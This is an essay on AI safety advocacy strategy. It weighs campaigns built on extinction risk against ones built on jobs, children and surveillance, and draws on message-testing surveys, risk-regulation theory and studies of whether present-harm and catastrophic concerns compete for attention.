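In 2023, the LessWrong user jacobjacob brought Elmore together with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Both had just attended a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office. Miles had carried a sign that read "Careful Now", partly because he wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign. He thought it almost dishonest to shout for a policy when he saw at least a 20% chance that it would make things worse.

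Elmore replied that a slogan can leave out detail and still be true. "Pause AI", for example, doesn't specify how long the pause should last or who should enforce it. She also thought listeners would mostly take away a more general message, that AI is dangerous and that something can be done about it.

But the slogan leaves even its basic scope unclear. Miles and Elmore broadly agreed about the danger of superintelligence but understood the slogan differently. Miles worried that people would apply it to narrow AI systems that improve or save lives, which he didn't want to pause. Elmore answered that she did want to pause development and deployment.

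A slogan is honest if the speaker believes what listeners will take it to mean. Elmore passes this test because she wants an indefinite worldwide pause. One of her fellow organisers might not, because he had told her he wasn't sure a pause would be good, though he was more confident that campaigning for one was good.

Miles also worried that campaigners who exaggerate to win may come to believe their own exaggerations. He compared careful thinking to work in a semiconductor laboratory, where a speck of dust can ruin everything, and politics to mud wrestling. Elmore thought people could switch between the two, and said she had not chosen protest because it was easy. By the end, Miles suspected that his community's reluctance even to consider advocacy was irrational, and he wanted somebody to do it, though he still didn't want to do it himself.

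They also disagreed about how many dangers a campaign should mention. Elmore was happy to give several reasons for a pause, from job losses to extinction. Miles thought if campaigners made three claims, their opponents would answer the weakest one and appear to win.

### The case for naming extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares put their claim that everyone will die in the title of their book. PauseAI also campaigns on extinction, as does ControlAI, a group that lobbies British lawmakers. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), by the originator of ControlAI's strategy, argues that politicians and voters hardly need persuading that extinction would be bad, but most have never heard that companies are trying to build superintelligence or that experts think it could kill everyone. It concludes that a campaign should focus on getting their attention, informing them and giving them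 something to do.

In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign for binding regulation, although policy experts had warned the group that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. A sceptical commenter counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112. The commenter then looked up what five of the 35 had said about AI, and found that one had given a speech about superintelligence, while the other four had said nothing or had discussed matters such as deepfakes and the climate impact of data centres. ControlAI's results are good evidence that politicians will listen to a warning about extinction, but they give little reason to expect difficult action in response.

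Campaigners on this side also fear that governments will deal only with the dangers people name. A law that protects teenagers from chatbots could work perfectly and still leave companies free to build superintelligence. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that in 2026 the G7 countries gave priority to child safety among AI risks, and that their ministers left loss of control out of their declaration. It also reports a search of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one.

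Some of this silence is deliberate. About ten civil society groups sent another international consultation a joint document that named no specific risk, though most of them had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI. They worried that officials who disagreed about a named risk would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign the joint document and sent its own submission.

ControlAI regards such caution as evasion. It accuses much of the field of always finding a respectable reason to discuss something else, partly to avoid alienating friends at AI companies. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* makes a related complaint that people with smaller concerns have taken over the name "AI safety".

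Before ControlAI adopted its present strategy, it campaigned on a smaller concern, deepfakes. One LessWrong commenter called that campaign misleading and suspected that ControlAI had mainly wanted to slow down AI. ControlAI denied misleading anyone, but any group that campaigns on a harm it considers secondary will invite the same suspicion.

### The case for starting with jobs, children and surveillance

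John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, also worries most about extinction. Yudkowsky's article in TIME drew him into the subject. But he told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", and that campaigners should actively seek out people who worry about their children or about a data centre next door. He complains that colleagues who refuse to do this are stuck.

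McCoy expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these issues symptoms of a single disease, a small group of unaccountable investors and executives gathering enormous power. If he is right, a march against surveillance is also partly a march against superintelligence. His diagnosis fits surveillance better than it fits misalignment, which would be just as dangerous under an accountable government.

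Protest turnout seems to support this side. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology founder on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites this contrast as evidence that the risk of extinction doesn't motivate people. But signing a petition takes less effort than going to a protest. A town can also block a building far more easily than a crowd in London can stop superintelligence, so people may stay at home because they see no chance of succeeding.

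The strategy also depends on rules against everyday harms helping to prevent catastrophic ones. After suicides linked to chatbots, for example, lawmakers might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the same rules could later help contain more dangerous systems, but they concede that lawmakers might only set age limits for chatbots.

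The Effective Altruism Forum post cites a British precedent. After the death of Molly Russell, her father publicly criticised Instagram's algorithm for pushing harmful content to her. The Online Safety Act that followed covered far more than his original complaint, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. This shows that a law can grow well beyond the case that prompted it, but not that such a law would grow to cover superintelligence, because the act still deals with what people encounter online.

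Sherman wants ordinary people to carry the message into their own communities, where AI researchers can sound like "strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language". Organisations have less control over such speakers. CAIS hired Sherman as its director of public engagement but parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". He said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the technology down.

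The two sides are partly talking about different audiences. ControlAI briefs lawmakers one at a time, while Sherman and McCoy want crowds. The Effective Altruism Forum post praises ControlAI's work in Parliament and objects only to using extinction to rouse the public. (Critics such as the commentator Anton Leicht oppose building a popular movement at all.)

### The Seismic message test

The Seismic Foundation's message test is the best-known evidence for starting with everyday harms. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They kept the messages similar in length so that any difference in response would come from the theme.

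Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message about three times, alongside different alternatives. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly, as they can when they score messages one at a time. A message scores zero if people pick it as most likely and least likely equally often.

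Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least motivating, and existential risk scored lowest.

Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could pull down the theme's average. The line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" sharply lowered the mental health average, which would have been zero without it. The existential risk score may also partly reflect the wording of its messages.

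The paper's summary overstates the result when it describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics". That theme came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The other limits are more serious. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and they wrote the messages. They measured what people said would make them act, not what people actually did. Their focus groups suggest that the difference matters, because people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The scores are also only relative, as in any forced ranking. None of the 18 messages was about surveillance, so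 the test can't show whether McCoy is right to include it.

The test also took place before the 2026 public warnings about rogue AI agents and Quinnipiac's September poll on human survival. People can be very concerned about extinction and still rank it last, but the October 2025 ranking may no longer hold.

### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to what they already believe and dismiss the message. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. If an AI system's abilities doubled every year, they would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, but most people would guess far less and find a warning about the near future unrealistic.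 The third is the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it connects to one's own life. A parent can imagine losing a child but has no experience of an AI takeover.

The researchers admit that they inferred these barriers from work on other subjects and have no experiments on AI. Their results are a poor fit for the idea that fear of death is a barrier, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk. They also note that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, roused the public, and they attribute this to millions of viewers remembering the bombed cities of the Second World War. If so, people can face the thought of mass death when they can picture it, and lack of personal experience is a greater barrier than fear of dying.

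A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction is unlikely or that other problems matter more. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023) supports this. The researchers recruited 1,101 Americans online and asked whether they agreed with the CAIS statement, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They then categorized the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, some of whom had more than one.

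| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many respondents objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others cared more about climate change, and younger people were more likely than older people to put other problems first (43% compared with 28%). One person saw more danger in governments using AI on their own people than in a rogue system.

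Both sides can use these results. Since the most common objection is that other problems matter more, a campaign about problems people already care about has an advantage. But only about ten people, or 1% of those surveyed, dismissed the danger as science fiction, so campaigners who avoid the subject for fear of sounding like science fiction are probably too cautious. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, so most people accept the warning about extinction, even if it doesn't make them act.

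The reasons people give may not be their real ones. Someone who can't bear to think about death is unlikely to write that down, so the study doesn't rule out the first barrier. Some answers are also out of date. One respondent doubted that AI was close to being dangerous because Siri couldn't reliably take dictation.

### A British trial in 2026

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a stronger experiment in March 2026. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. The organisation planned to split respondents into groups, show each group different harms, and compare the groups on what they intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

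*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the results of a trial that randomised 3,467 British adults. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient findings afterwards. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index appears to rate each harm relative to the highest-scoring one, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

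Extinction came last in both countries, in tests with different designs and researchers, so the Seismic result was probably not just an effect of its wording. It is less clear which message works best. Jobs ranked first in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but fell well behind the environment in Britain. The post concludes that people act when a harm is specific, local and immediate, and when they think they can fight it.

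More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But the post gives that figure for all participants combined, so it doesn't show that people who had read about extinction signed less often than the others.

Neither experiment tested whether people recruited through an everyday harm later support limits on superintelligence, as Sherman's side roads require. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots may go on to support such limits, or may lose interest once the chatbots have age checks. To find out, researchers would have to recruit one group through an everyday harm and a similar group through a warning about extinction, then follow both for months.

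## The case for leaving the agenda to specialists

Campaigners disagree about whether to emphasize extinction or jobs, but they all want a popular movement to support AI safety. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that such a movement would do the field more harm than good.

Leicht objects to the field's funders and organisations recruiting people who worry about AI and presenting them to politicians as a bloc, though he doesn't mind the worry itself. He expects few to join over loss of control alone and most to join because of jobs, the environment, inequality or dislike of technology companies. Only a very simple message, he thinks, could unite them. Polls so far support his expectation, since hardly any voters both think extinction likely and rank AI among their top issues.

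### Demands that go out of date

Useful safety policy depends on technical facts that keep changing. Leicht's examples include how good Chinese models are and how developers divide computing power between training a model and running it. In 2023 campaigners wanted a pause at the level of GPT-4, and other proposals applied to any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. If developers can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, a limit on training computation misses part of the danger. Leicht thinks a movement built on either demand would have been stuck with it by 2025. A few experts can drop an obsolete proposal quickly, but people who have marched for it may see the change as a betrayal.

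Leicht compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand. He thinks nobody could have redirected them to a different one. But Nigel Farage later gathered many of the same voters behind a new party, Reform UK, so movements may change their demands more easily than Leicht allows, though the new demands may be no wiser.

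Some demands also stay relevant as AI changes. MIRI and PauseAI already wanted a worldwide halt to frontier AI, although Leicht writes that the field has no goal as ambitious as leaving the EU. A voter can support a halt without knowing how many calculations go into a training run, and specialists can revise the technical limits when needed. This doesn't help specialists who oppose a halt and want, say, better testing. Leicht doubts that modest measures such as transparency rules can rally a movement.

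He also warns that vague public support for regulating AI lets politicians satisfy voters with a law that does nothing about dangerous systems.

### Progress that nobody can see

Nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction, whereas road-safety campaigners can count deaths. If deaths stop falling after a seat-belt law, the campaigners can move on to speed limits, and their supporters will understand why. Some apparent victories over extinction risk may even make things worse. For example, if a company responds to public pressure by keeping its most advanced model for internal use, outsiders may learn less about what the model can do.

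If the movement has no measure of success, Leicht expects its members to pursue whatever feels like progress. The movement would then drift towards more popular causes, which is how he thinks movement capture would happen.

But specialists can't see whether the risk is falling either. A research institute can count the papers it publishes, and a lobbying group can count the laws it helps pass, even while the danger grows. Small groups of experts may notice their mistakes sooner. MIRI's leaders did judge that their research programme had largely failed, but it took them years. Leicht's point is a reason to doubt any organisation's account of its own progress, including a think tank's.

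### Support that looks bought

Leicht credits the defeat of a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 partly to public opposition that senators believed was genuine. In his view, politicians care about 5,000 angry callers mainly because the calls suggest that many more voters feel the same way. If opponents can show that a foundation paid to recruit the callers, the calls become weak evidence of what other voters think, and even people who would have called anyway look bought. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching where the field's money came from.

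A senator can, however, judge the national mood from polls instead of phone calls. Polls show that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and that result doesn't depend on who organised a campaign. Calls mainly show how strongly people feel. Paid organisers weaken that evidence, but it still has some value if the callers are real constituents who mean what they say. Unions and churches organise their members too. The danger is greatest when a group hides its funding, so Leicht's argument supports disclosing funding more than it supports staying out of organising.

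### Experts who share the blame

Most people know little about AI safety, so a protest may form their whole impression of it. Leicht says the field has already suffered for its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist donor convicted of fraud. A protest movement would get far more coverage than research does, and opponents could blame researchers for its worst moments.

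Elmore expected the opposite, that calls for a pause would make smaller demands look moderate. Leicht concedes that much research supports this, but only where the public sees the moderates as clearly distinct from the radicals. He doubts that AI safety groups could stay distinct, because they would probably share funders. They don't keep much distance in public either, since Soares and Elmore both spoke at the protest outside Anthropic.

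There is little sign that experts have lost their audience since his essay. Ten months after it, dozens of members of Congress had publicly discussed advanced AI. This is weak evidence against him, because AI also became much more capable in those months, and more members might have discussed it without the protests.

### Many small groups instead of one movement

Leicht would prefer a mix of small organisations, each speaking for one group of people or working on one issue. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress by supporting laws against child sexual abuse material. Other groups could represent workers, or artists who want copyright protection. Newcomers can't easily capture a group with a narrow purpose. If such a group makes a mistake, few people will blame safety researchers, because they won't think of it as a safety group. Researchers could work with it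 on a bill that matters to both, then look for other allies for the next one.

Under this plan, specialists would keep control of the agenda, and the public, or parts of it, would be an occasional ally. But the public would help most on issues where specialists need help least. An illustrators' group that wants payment for its members' pictures, for example, has little reason to use its influence to push for limits on superintelligence.

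It is also hard to reconcile with Leicht's warning about bought support. If safety funders pay for groups partly because the public won't recognise them as safety groups, opponents will have a more damaging scandal than an open movement could give them. ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes drew this kind of suspicion.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic objection. It compares even the most ingenious policy that could pass today to a spiderweb in front of a Boeing 747, and concludes that campaigners must first make a pause politically plausible. Leicht's plan will appeal more to people who think modest laws can reduce the danger than to those who think only a halt can.

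### Asteroids, biological weapons and corn

The field may not need voters' support. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, another forum post, argues that lobbying officials is quicker than persuading millions of people and less likely to divide them along party lines. Officials also have reasons to prevent disasters, such as avoiding future scandals and keeping the country stable. According to the post, bureaucrats have dealt with the best-handled risks, including asteroid impacts and biological weapons, without any popular demand.

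Asteroids are a fairly good example. Few voters have asked for protection from them, but NASA has found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. It has done less well with asteroids that could destroy a city. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, and NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin, partly for lack of money. Officials may recognise a danger without voters' help and still give it little funding.

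Biological weapons are a poor example. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, at a time of public anger over the army's chemical weapons, which had been linked to the deaths of thousands of sheep in Utah. The treaty that followed in 1972 banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. A ban on superintelligence might not survive one such violation.

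Officials who deal with asteroids also don't have to fight an industry that profits from them, whereas officials who want to restrict AI face companies with far more money than their critics. The post itself mentions corn subsidies and copyright extensions as issues on which politicians cooperate while the public pays no attention, and both benefit well-organised industries at other people's expense. These examples suggest that quiet politics often favours whoever has the best lobbyists, and the AI safety field doesn't have them.

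Policies that voters did little to bring about can also be reversed quickly. According to the post, officials produced an executive order on AI without much public pressure. President Biden signed such an order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

McCoy, of Humans First, thinks it is too late for quiet politics. He told Transformer that Congress will act on AI either way, and that the constituencies that organise will shape its laws. If the field avoids politics, he said, "its concerns will be left out." *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* similarly says that the populist movement is happening regardless. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep AI out of public debate, but a weaker one to Leicht, whose small groups would also be present in Congress. He and McCoy disagree about whether the field should lead a broad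 coalition or borrow parts of one.

### Breyer's vicious circle

The case for specialists draws on an older theory about why democracies handle risk badly. Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who soon afterwards joined the US Supreme Court, set it out in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. According to a review with the same title (Zubler 1994), Breyer thought regulators spent huge sums on tiny risks and neglected larger ones.

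Extra cleanup at a toxic waste site in New Hampshire cost $9.3 million and made the soil clean enough for a child to safely eat some of it on 245 days a year instead of 70. The site was a swamp where no children played, and more than half of the volatile chemicals would soon have evaporated anyway. One aviation rule cost about $100,000 per life saved, while a hazardous waste rule cost $4.2 billion. Publicity also seemed to determine which dangers received attention. The public worried about industrial pollution in rivers and hardly at all about radon, an invisible radioactive gas that collects in houses, while experts at the Environmental Protection Agency ranked radon as the greater risk.

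In Breyer's account, people overestimate a risk and Congress responds with strict but inconsistent laws. The science is uncertain, so the rules look arbitrary. People then trust the government less and demand even stricter laws. He wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, protected from political pressure, to compare risks across the whole government and move money to where it would save the most lives. Joe Biden, who chaired Breyer's confirmation hearings in the Senate, called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer answered that Congress and the public could supervise a single group with published criteria more easily than hundreds of scattered decisions.

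Heinzerling, in *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions*, traces much of the evidence for such extreme differences in cost to one table that a government economist prepared in the 1980s. Zubler suspects that Breyer underestimated what ordinary people can understand, because workers judge the dangers of their own jobs fairly accurately.

Breyer's method also needs a reasonable estimate of each risk. Scientists can measure radon in a basement and study how often it causes cancer. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, and experts are divided. A group of civil servants could compare AI-assisted fraud with car accidents, but they would have little evidence for comparing either with extinction.

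### How a fear can feed on itself

Publicity can shape public fears through an availability cascade, in which a fear grows because people keep hearing others repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the finding that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Suppose a mother reads that a chatbot harmed a teenager and tells two friends. The friends have no information of their own, so they take her alarm as evidence and pass it on. Another parent has doubts but keeps quiet to avoid seeming heartless. Each retelling makes the danger easier to recall, so it seems more likely, although nobody has learned anything new about how often it happens.

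Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a canal where a company had buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, read frightening newspaper stories about the waste and began going door to door. She and other campaigners once decided to take a child's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. In 1980 the press obtained a study, not yet reviewed by other scientists, that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Residents then held two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families.

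Reviewers later rejected the chromosome study, and follow-up studies found no unusual pattern of illness. By then Congress had passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved Love Canal was ever a significant danger. They relied on studies available in 1999, and some effects of chemicals can take decades to appear.

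They call people like Gibbs availability entrepreneurs, and the label would fit Yudkowsky and Sherman too. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor and prominent opponent of AI safety campaigns, writes in *Availability Cascades* that the theory is the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. It has an obvious appeal for someone who thinks fears about AI are baseless.

But the theory doesn't show that a particular fear is baseless. Kuran and Sunstein say that cascades often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and their examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights. People can also copy each other's calm. If early reports make a danger sound minor, anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish, so worried people keep quiet. Something like this may have happened among AI specialists, who, according to CAIS, found it hard to voice their most serious concerns.

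Kuran and Sunstein wanted to slow cascades down without taking decisions away from voters. They proposed scientific review of alarming claims, a public website comparing risks, and a congressional committee to set priorities. They also thought voters, not experts, should judge how much different harms matter. If regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal plants, a government could still reasonably regulate coal plants first.

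Their remedies depend on whether someone can check that a fear is justified. At Love Canal the government tested 6,000 samples of soil, air and water. Researchers can test today's AI models, but not a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Kuran and Sunstein also cite evidence that when prediction is especially difficult, experts with scientific models can be more overconfident than lay people, who know how little they understand. Superintelligence may well be that difficult to predict.

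### Whether experts' values affect their judgement

Sunstein (2005) took the argument further in *Laws of Fear*, attacking the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. He argued that precautions create their own risks. According to *Key Insight* (2016), from the legal scholar Dan Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, Sunstein blamed public conflicts over risk on quick, intuitive thinking. He wanted to give more power to expert agencies, whose staff would reason slowly and deliberately.

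Sunstein kept a narrow exception, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for the most serious risks, so his position doesn't support dismissing the danger of superintelligence. Whether the exception covers superintelligence depends on how seriously one takes the probability of disaster, which experts disagree about.

Kahan thought Sunstein had misunderstood where fears come from. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argued that people tend to see risks in ways that fit their idea of a good society, which they call cultural cognition. They found that it explained disagreements among experts as well as among the public. An expert who distrusts big companies and one who distrusts government might read the same evidence about AI and worry about different things. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, a reply to Sunstein, Kahan and Slovic (2006) concluded that anyone truly committed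 to democracy cannot simply dismiss popular fears as errors of reasoning.

Even a count of lives saved can depend on value judgements. Kuran and Sunstein repeat an estimate that the US government could save 60,000 more people a year without spending more. Heinzerling, in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, objects that the research behind the estimate relies on controversial moral judgements about whose lives are worth saving. She also rejects the popular claim that the research shows that federal rules kill 60,000 Americans a year.

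Kahan's reply weakens the claim that experts are neutral, but it doesn't show that everyone is equally good at judging facts. A chemist's politics may influence how she interprets a study of pesticides, but she will still understand it better than most voters. Kahan and his colleagues also saw one good reason to leave risk to experts, which is that a dry calculation of costs and benefits can keep people from using the law to fight over whose way of life is better.

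### Who pays the specialists

Breyer and Sunstein wanted to give more power to public officials, whom Congress or the president can overrule. Many AI safety specialists work for AI companies, and others depend on a few wealthy donors. The argument for insulating experts is harder to apply to them, because employers, not voters, can dismiss them.

Some insiders interviewed by FAR AI see the problem. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the field to a world in which people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. "You might think that something was going wrong," he said. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, said outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the field's stated motives when acting on those motives tends to produce the same results as deliberate power-seeking.

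A researcher whose salary and shares depend on an AI company has a financial reason to believe that the company can build superintelligence safely. Such researchers may be honest and still give their employer the benefit of the doubt. But they have access to unreleased models and internal data, so a government that ignored them would lose some of the best evidence. Nonprofit researchers have less reason to protect the companies, but an organisation that raises money to prevent extinction has a reason to keep its donors worried.

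## Whether everyday concerns crowd out catastrophic ones

Much of the dispute over the AI safety agenda comes from a belief that attention to one worry about AI takes attention away from another. People on both sides hold this belief, but they disagree about which worry is losing attention.

Critics of the AI safety field fear that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. On this view, people hurt by biased software today have to wait for justice until researchers have dealt with a speculative danger. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," the editors of Nature wrote in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, quotes and answers their editorial.

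Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* criticizes AI safety by comparing it with prison reform. Many reformers had little room to challenge imprisonment itself, so they could argue only about how fairly officials searched and arrested each person. Activists who object to how AI companies gather data and use workers could likewise be left with nothing to argue about except technical audits.

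Many people in the safety field have the opposite fear, that concern about present harms will push extinction off the agenda. Yudkowsky has complained that smaller problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone, and the G7's choice of child safety over loss of control is the sort of result he and ControlAI have in mind. They also think that halting more powerful AI would slow some layoffs, while rules for chatbots would not slow superintelligence. A halt would do less about surveillance, since governments could keep using the models they already have.

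Everyday concerns could crowd out catastrophic ones in funding and legislation without doing so in public opinion. A voter can easily worry about both, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited days in session.

### Attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first fear in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

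In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in how dramatic they were. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

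People who read about existential threats came to think AI more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
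| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested many hypotheses, which makes flukes more likely.

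Only the drop of 0.42 in the second study supports the distraction argument. It just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. The one clear effect in the table went the other way. People in the first study who had read about extinction thought AI was more capable of immediate harm.

The lack of a clear effect doesn't rule out a small distraction effect. The third study's published figures imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, at least in the short run.

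Participants also answered after a single set of headlines, while critics worry about years of coverage. The ratings also show little about which harm people would put first. The first two studies recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI, but the article focuses on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the article's title does, saying only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

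Google searches also suggest that talk of extinction didn't draw attention away from everyday concerns about AI. People searched more for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" after the burst of news about extinction in spring 2023 than before it. But ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general, so those searches might have risen even further without the talk of extinction.

There is much less evidence on whether everyday concerns crowd out catastrophic ones. For their third study, Hoes and Gilardi chart how people who had read about immediate harms and people in the control group rated existential risks. Their article doesn't discuss that comparison or give the size of any difference, but their data are public, so another researcher could calculate it. The Seismic message test doesn't answer the question either, because it measured which messages would make people act, and a message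 can be weak even if no other message has displaced it.

A better experiment would test over several months whether each kind of concern crowds out the other. Researchers could send one group a weekly newsletter about extinction, a second group one about jobs and surveillance, and a third group one about an unrelated topic. At the end, they could ask everyone to name the country's most important problems, without giving them a list, and to divide $100 among charities. If readers of the jobs newsletter gave less to preventing extinction than the third group did, that would be some evidence that everyday concerns crowd out catastrophic ones.

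### Money and research

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first diverts resources from existing ones. Two months earlier, and three months after the CAIS statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation had given her organisation $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much a year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Ford also raised its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another group that studies present harms, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to work of this kind.

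Funding for work on present harms evidently continued after extinction risk became news. But foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so these grants may have been decided too early to show an effect, and nobody knows what the foundations would have given otherwise. Work on present harms and work on extinction risk also tend to have different donors. Money that Coefficient Giving spends on alignment would probably have gone to another cause popular with effective altruists, such as malaria, rather than to a campaign against biased software.

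*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers increased from 34 a year to 1,282, or from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 a year to 1,213, and their share stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025. The only hint that safety displaced ethics comes from the machine learning and language conferences, where the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%.

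Silva and Oduro hold the first fear themselves, and their most striking results concern neglect. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities. Yet ethics papers focused on race increased from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, about as fast as ethics research as a whole. Safety researchers mostly ignored racial harm, but there is little sign that they reduced other researchers' work on it. If neglect is the problem, safety researchers could fix it by studying more kinds of harm without cutting back their current work.

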